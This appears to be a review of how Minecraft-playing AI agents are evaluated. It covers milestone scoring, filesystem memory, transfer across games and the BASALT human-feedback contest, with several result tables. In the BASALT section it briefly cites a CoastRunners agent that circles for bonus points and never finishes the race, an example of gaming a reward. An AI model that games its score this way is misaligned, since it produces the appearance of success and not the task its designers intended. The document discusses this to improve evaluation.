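Knowing about a game does not enable a language model to play it, either. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional games from the screen with a mouse and keyboard. For comparison, the team tested ordinary Gemini models in the ten games and simulated worlds where SIMA 2 had trained. Gemini Pro succeeded in 7.0% of tasks and the smaller Flash-Lite in 3.2%, despite considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2, a Flash-Lite model trained further on human play and by reinforcement learning, came close to human success rates.

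A high success rate on the pickaxe task is evidence that an agent can carry out a long plan, but only weak evidence that it could work out such a plan in an unfamiliar game.

### Milestones that give away the route

The developers of VPT and Dreamer 4 worked out the route in advance, for VPT's rewards and for Dreamer 4's task list.

Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their agents similar help in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*. They tested language models on mining a diamond from scratch in 12,000 steps (10 minutes) and on killing the Ender Dragon in 36,000 steps (30 minutes). The diamond task has 10 milestones, and the dragon task has 24, including those 10 and the diamond pickaxe. Agents score one point per milestone, in any order. On every turn, the prompt shows the agent's progress and the next milestone on the list.

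The models played with and without a lasting memory, which is a folder of files. Software stores pictures, positions and the results of actions there, and the model adds notes and reusable scripts. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Diamond, no memory | Diamond, with memory | Dragon, no memory | Dragon, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 of 10 | 9.7 | 6.0 of 24 | 10.7 |
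| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 16.0 |

Without memory, even GPT-6 Astra reached only about six milestones on either task, although the prompt gave the route. With memory, it mined a diamond in all three ten-minute runs and scored 16 in all three dragon runs. The first 16 milestones on the dragon list run past the diamond pickaxe to netherrack, a rock from the Nether, so it very probably made the pickaxe in each of those runs. Three successes in three runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. When these agents died, they restarted in the same world with an empty inventory but kept their notes on where things were, which gave them an advantage over VPT.

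Milestones also show where agents fail. None of these agents killed the dragon, a task that took the four Gemini agents 27 hours, so the success rate alone would be zero for every model, with or without memory. Milestone counts distinguish an agent that stalls around iron ore from one that enters the Nether. Researchers can keep this benefit without giving away the route by counting milestones but leaving them out of the prompt and the reward.

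### Luck in the search for diamonds

Some worlds have diamonds in an open cave near the starting point, and in others a player can dig for half an hour and find none. One attempt is therefore poor evidence of an agent's ability, but luck averages out over many new worlds. Searching also takes skill. In EviCraft's underground test, which always used the same world, volunteers made the pickaxe twice as often as DeepSeek when neither had information about hidden ore.

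The test worlds need to be new to the agent. Su and colleagues gave fresh agents the memory of an earlier agent that had explored a world, and asked them to find and mine iron, gold or diamond in the same world. Only 1 of 12 attempts succeeded without inherited memory, compared with 11 of 12 with the full memory. Agents whose inherited memory ended before the earlier agent had found the ore did no better than agents with none. The memory helped because it included the ore's location, so an agent with a lasting memory could score very well in a world it had already explored without getting any better at searching.

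### Agents trained for one chain

VPT trained on a single goal for the equivalent of almost 27 years. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how such training affects an agent's other abilities. It contains 3,452 small tasks, such as sleeping in a bed or hunting a sheep, which can be combined with "and", "or" and "then". For each test, the language model GPT-4o writes the starting conditions, including the items, animals and weather, and a simulator checks that they work.

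GPT-4o also scores each attempt, using one in every 30 frames of a video. It grades six aspects, including progress on the task, which it scores from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues compared two VPT models, from before and after reinforcement learning for diamonds, on 35 tasks with 30 attempts each. They also tested GROOT, an agent that imitates a reference video of the task.

| Task | VPT, cloning only | VPT, trained for diamonds | GROOT |
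|---|---|---|---|
| Make a crafting table from scratch | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Mine a diamond from scratch | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Mine diamond ore, supplies provided | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Find a forest | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fight zombies | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Till soil and plant seeds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the diamond-trained agent scored lower than the cloned model on 19 of the 35 tasks, higher on 14 and the same on 2. It was worse at all ten navigation and combat tasks but better at four of the five crafting tasks. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent does much worse on tasks unrelated to its goal, but these results are more mixed. VPT takes no instructions, so neither version was told which task it was facing. An agent that always collects wood for a pickaxe will score badly at fighting zombies even if it could learn to fight them.

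Small changes to a task can also lower an agent's score. GROOT scored 0.85 at sleeping in a bed in front of it on an open plain. It scored 0.50 when both were inside a house, and in some attempts it opened a chest or walked out of the door. The diamond pickaxe task varies the landscape in every attempt but keeps the same goal, recipes and empty starting inventory.

Some of MCU's tasks come from the collection released with the MineDojo simulator. *MineDojo* (2022) describes thousands of tasks, some that a program can check and others that are creative. The release also includes videos, wiki pages and forum discussions for agents to learn from.

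Zheng and colleagues found many of the creative tasks unusable. For example, two entries both require a Nether portal, and another requires the agent to design and build a transport system for "your city".

Creative tasks are also hard to judge automatically. MineDojo introduced MineCLIP, a model trained on YouTube videos to judge such tasks, and reported that it agreed well with people. In Zheng and colleagues' test of picking the better of two videos, MineCLIP scored 34.6 out of 100, compared with 84.0 for GPT-4o. The test left out every pair that the human players had called a tie or had judged bad on both sides, so it favours clear cases.

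### Goals that people have to judge

A program can check an inventory for a diamond pickaxe, but it cannot easily judge whether a waterfall looks good. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest for goals that are hard to check automatically. They were concerned that an agent trained on a score learns whatever raises the score. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for instance, an agent kept circling to collect bonus items and never finished the race.

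BASALT gives agents the materials they need for four tasks: finding a cave; making a waterfall and taking a "photograph" of it by throwing a snowball; building a pen in a village and leading a pair of animals into it; and building a house that matches the village without damaging anything. Judges watch videos of two agents and choose the one that did better. The TrueSkill rating system turns these choices into scores.

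*Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different methods and had similar overall results, but did well on different tasks. A contest with only one of the four tasks could have produced a clear winner and hidden how evenly matched the teams were.

The organisers of the 2022 contest gave the 63 teams VPT as a starting point, so the teams' agents could already walk and explore. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports the scores on a scale where zero is average and one unit is one standard deviation.

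| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| VPT cloned on the tasks | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |
| Expert player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| Expert player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |

The winning agent, built by GoUp, was furthest behind people on the animal pen, a task with several stages and moving targets. GoUp had designed it for these four tasks. The agent used VPT to walk, image recognisers trained on pictures the team had labelled by hand to find animals and places for fences, and hand-written rules to decide what to do next. Human judging therefore does not stop developers from tailoring an agent to a test, although tailoring it to four different goals takes more work than tailoring it to one.

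Human judgments are also less decisive than an inventory check. In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons a draw. In 2022 the share fell to 27–44%, depending on the task, but the organisers had switched from contractors to online crowd workers, which may explain part of the drop.

### Learning from earlier attempts

Every attempt at the diamond pickaxe starts from nothing, so a success rate does not measure whether an agent improves with experience. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests this with 80 tasks arranged in 19 chains. The agent first practises on one set of tasks. The researchers then reset the world and the inventory, let the agent keep only what it has stored, such as notes or a skill library, and give it a new task. They compare agents that practised on related tasks with agents that practised on unrelated tasks, on the related tasks in shuffled order,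 or not at all.

The table gives the average share of the new task's stages that agents completed.

| New task | No practice | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting with another kind of wood | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Another wooden tool | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Another stone tool | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related practice never helped on this measure, and on both tool tasks it was associated with worse results. But each figure comes from only five runs. On the wood task, the 95% interval for the advantage of related practice over unrelated and shuffled practice runs from −72 to +82 percentage points, so the test could have missed a large effect.

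The agents that Song and colleagues tested were also weak. In a separate test without practice, the three best controllers each made 42 attempts at chains that include collecting wood. Each reached planks in 20 to 23 attempts, sticks in at most 14 and a crafting table in at most 2. An agent that seldom makes a crafting table has little chance to use anything it has learned about tools.

Su and colleagues did find that an earlier agent's scripts helped, with agents that could finish their tasks. They gave agents these scripts and set them three new tasks, with five attempts per condition. The average time fell from 2,422 steps to 1,705 for making an iron shield, from 2,010 to 1,867 for climbing out of a sealed pocket underground, and from 640 to 476 for cooking meat. Unlike Song and colleagues, they did not compare these scripts with scripts from unrelated practice, so some of the gain may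 come from having any working scripts.

### Skills that carry over

To test transfer into Minecraft, the SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on play from other games and then gave it 50 kinds of MineDojo task in fighting, harvesting and crafting, each from 15 different starts. It completed tasks of 26 kinds. The team's previous agent, SIMA 1, completed tasks of two kinds, collecting dirt and fighting a spider.

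People who played video games but were new to Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the tasks. That is a success rate, while 26 of 50 is a count of task types, so the two are not directly comparable. Gemini's general training data also included plenty of Minecraft, so the game was not as new to SIMA 2 as it was to those players. The tasks were mostly short, and the SIMA Team lists very long tasks among the agent's remaining weaknesses.

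StructAgent shares a design, rather than a trained skill, between the desktop and Minecraft. In both, the agent counts a step as done only after a separate check, which in Minecraft is based on the inventory. STEVE-1, the controller that Optimus-1 also uses, does the mining. Wu and colleagues tested StructAgent on five of the seven groups in Optimus-1's benchmark, leaving out diamond and armour.

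| Group | Tasks | StructAgent | Optimus-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 12 | 100% | 99% |
| Stone | 10 | 70% | 92% |
| Iron | 17 | 65% | 47% |
| Golden | 7 | 86% | 9% |
| Redstone | 7 | 57% | 25% |
| Average over tasks | 53 | 76% | 59% |

StructAgent's rates match one attempt per task (7 of 10, 11 of 17, 6 of 7 and 4 of 7). If Wu and colleagues ran the test that way, the true rate for the golden group could be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%. Even the low end would be a large improvement on Optimus-1. But gold and redstone ore are much more common than diamonds, so the result is weak evidence about the diamond pickaxe.

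The filesystem-memory study comes closest to testing whether agents that do well on the diamond chain also do well on other long tasks. Su and colleagues ran the same three models on 25 circuit-editing tasks in KiCad, a program for designing electronics. They tested four set-ups, which were no lasting memory, two earlier memory designs and their own. With their memory, GPT-6 Astra's average KiCad score rose from 0.267 to 0.440 out of 1. Across all 12 combinations of model and set-up, the average number of diamond milestones and the KiCad score correlate at about 0.94.

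The association between the two tasks is strong, but much of it comes from the memory set-ups, which helped on both, and each combination had only three runs. It applies to general-purpose language models but not to VPT, which made real diamond pickaxes after learning only from Minecraft and would have no chance with the circuits.
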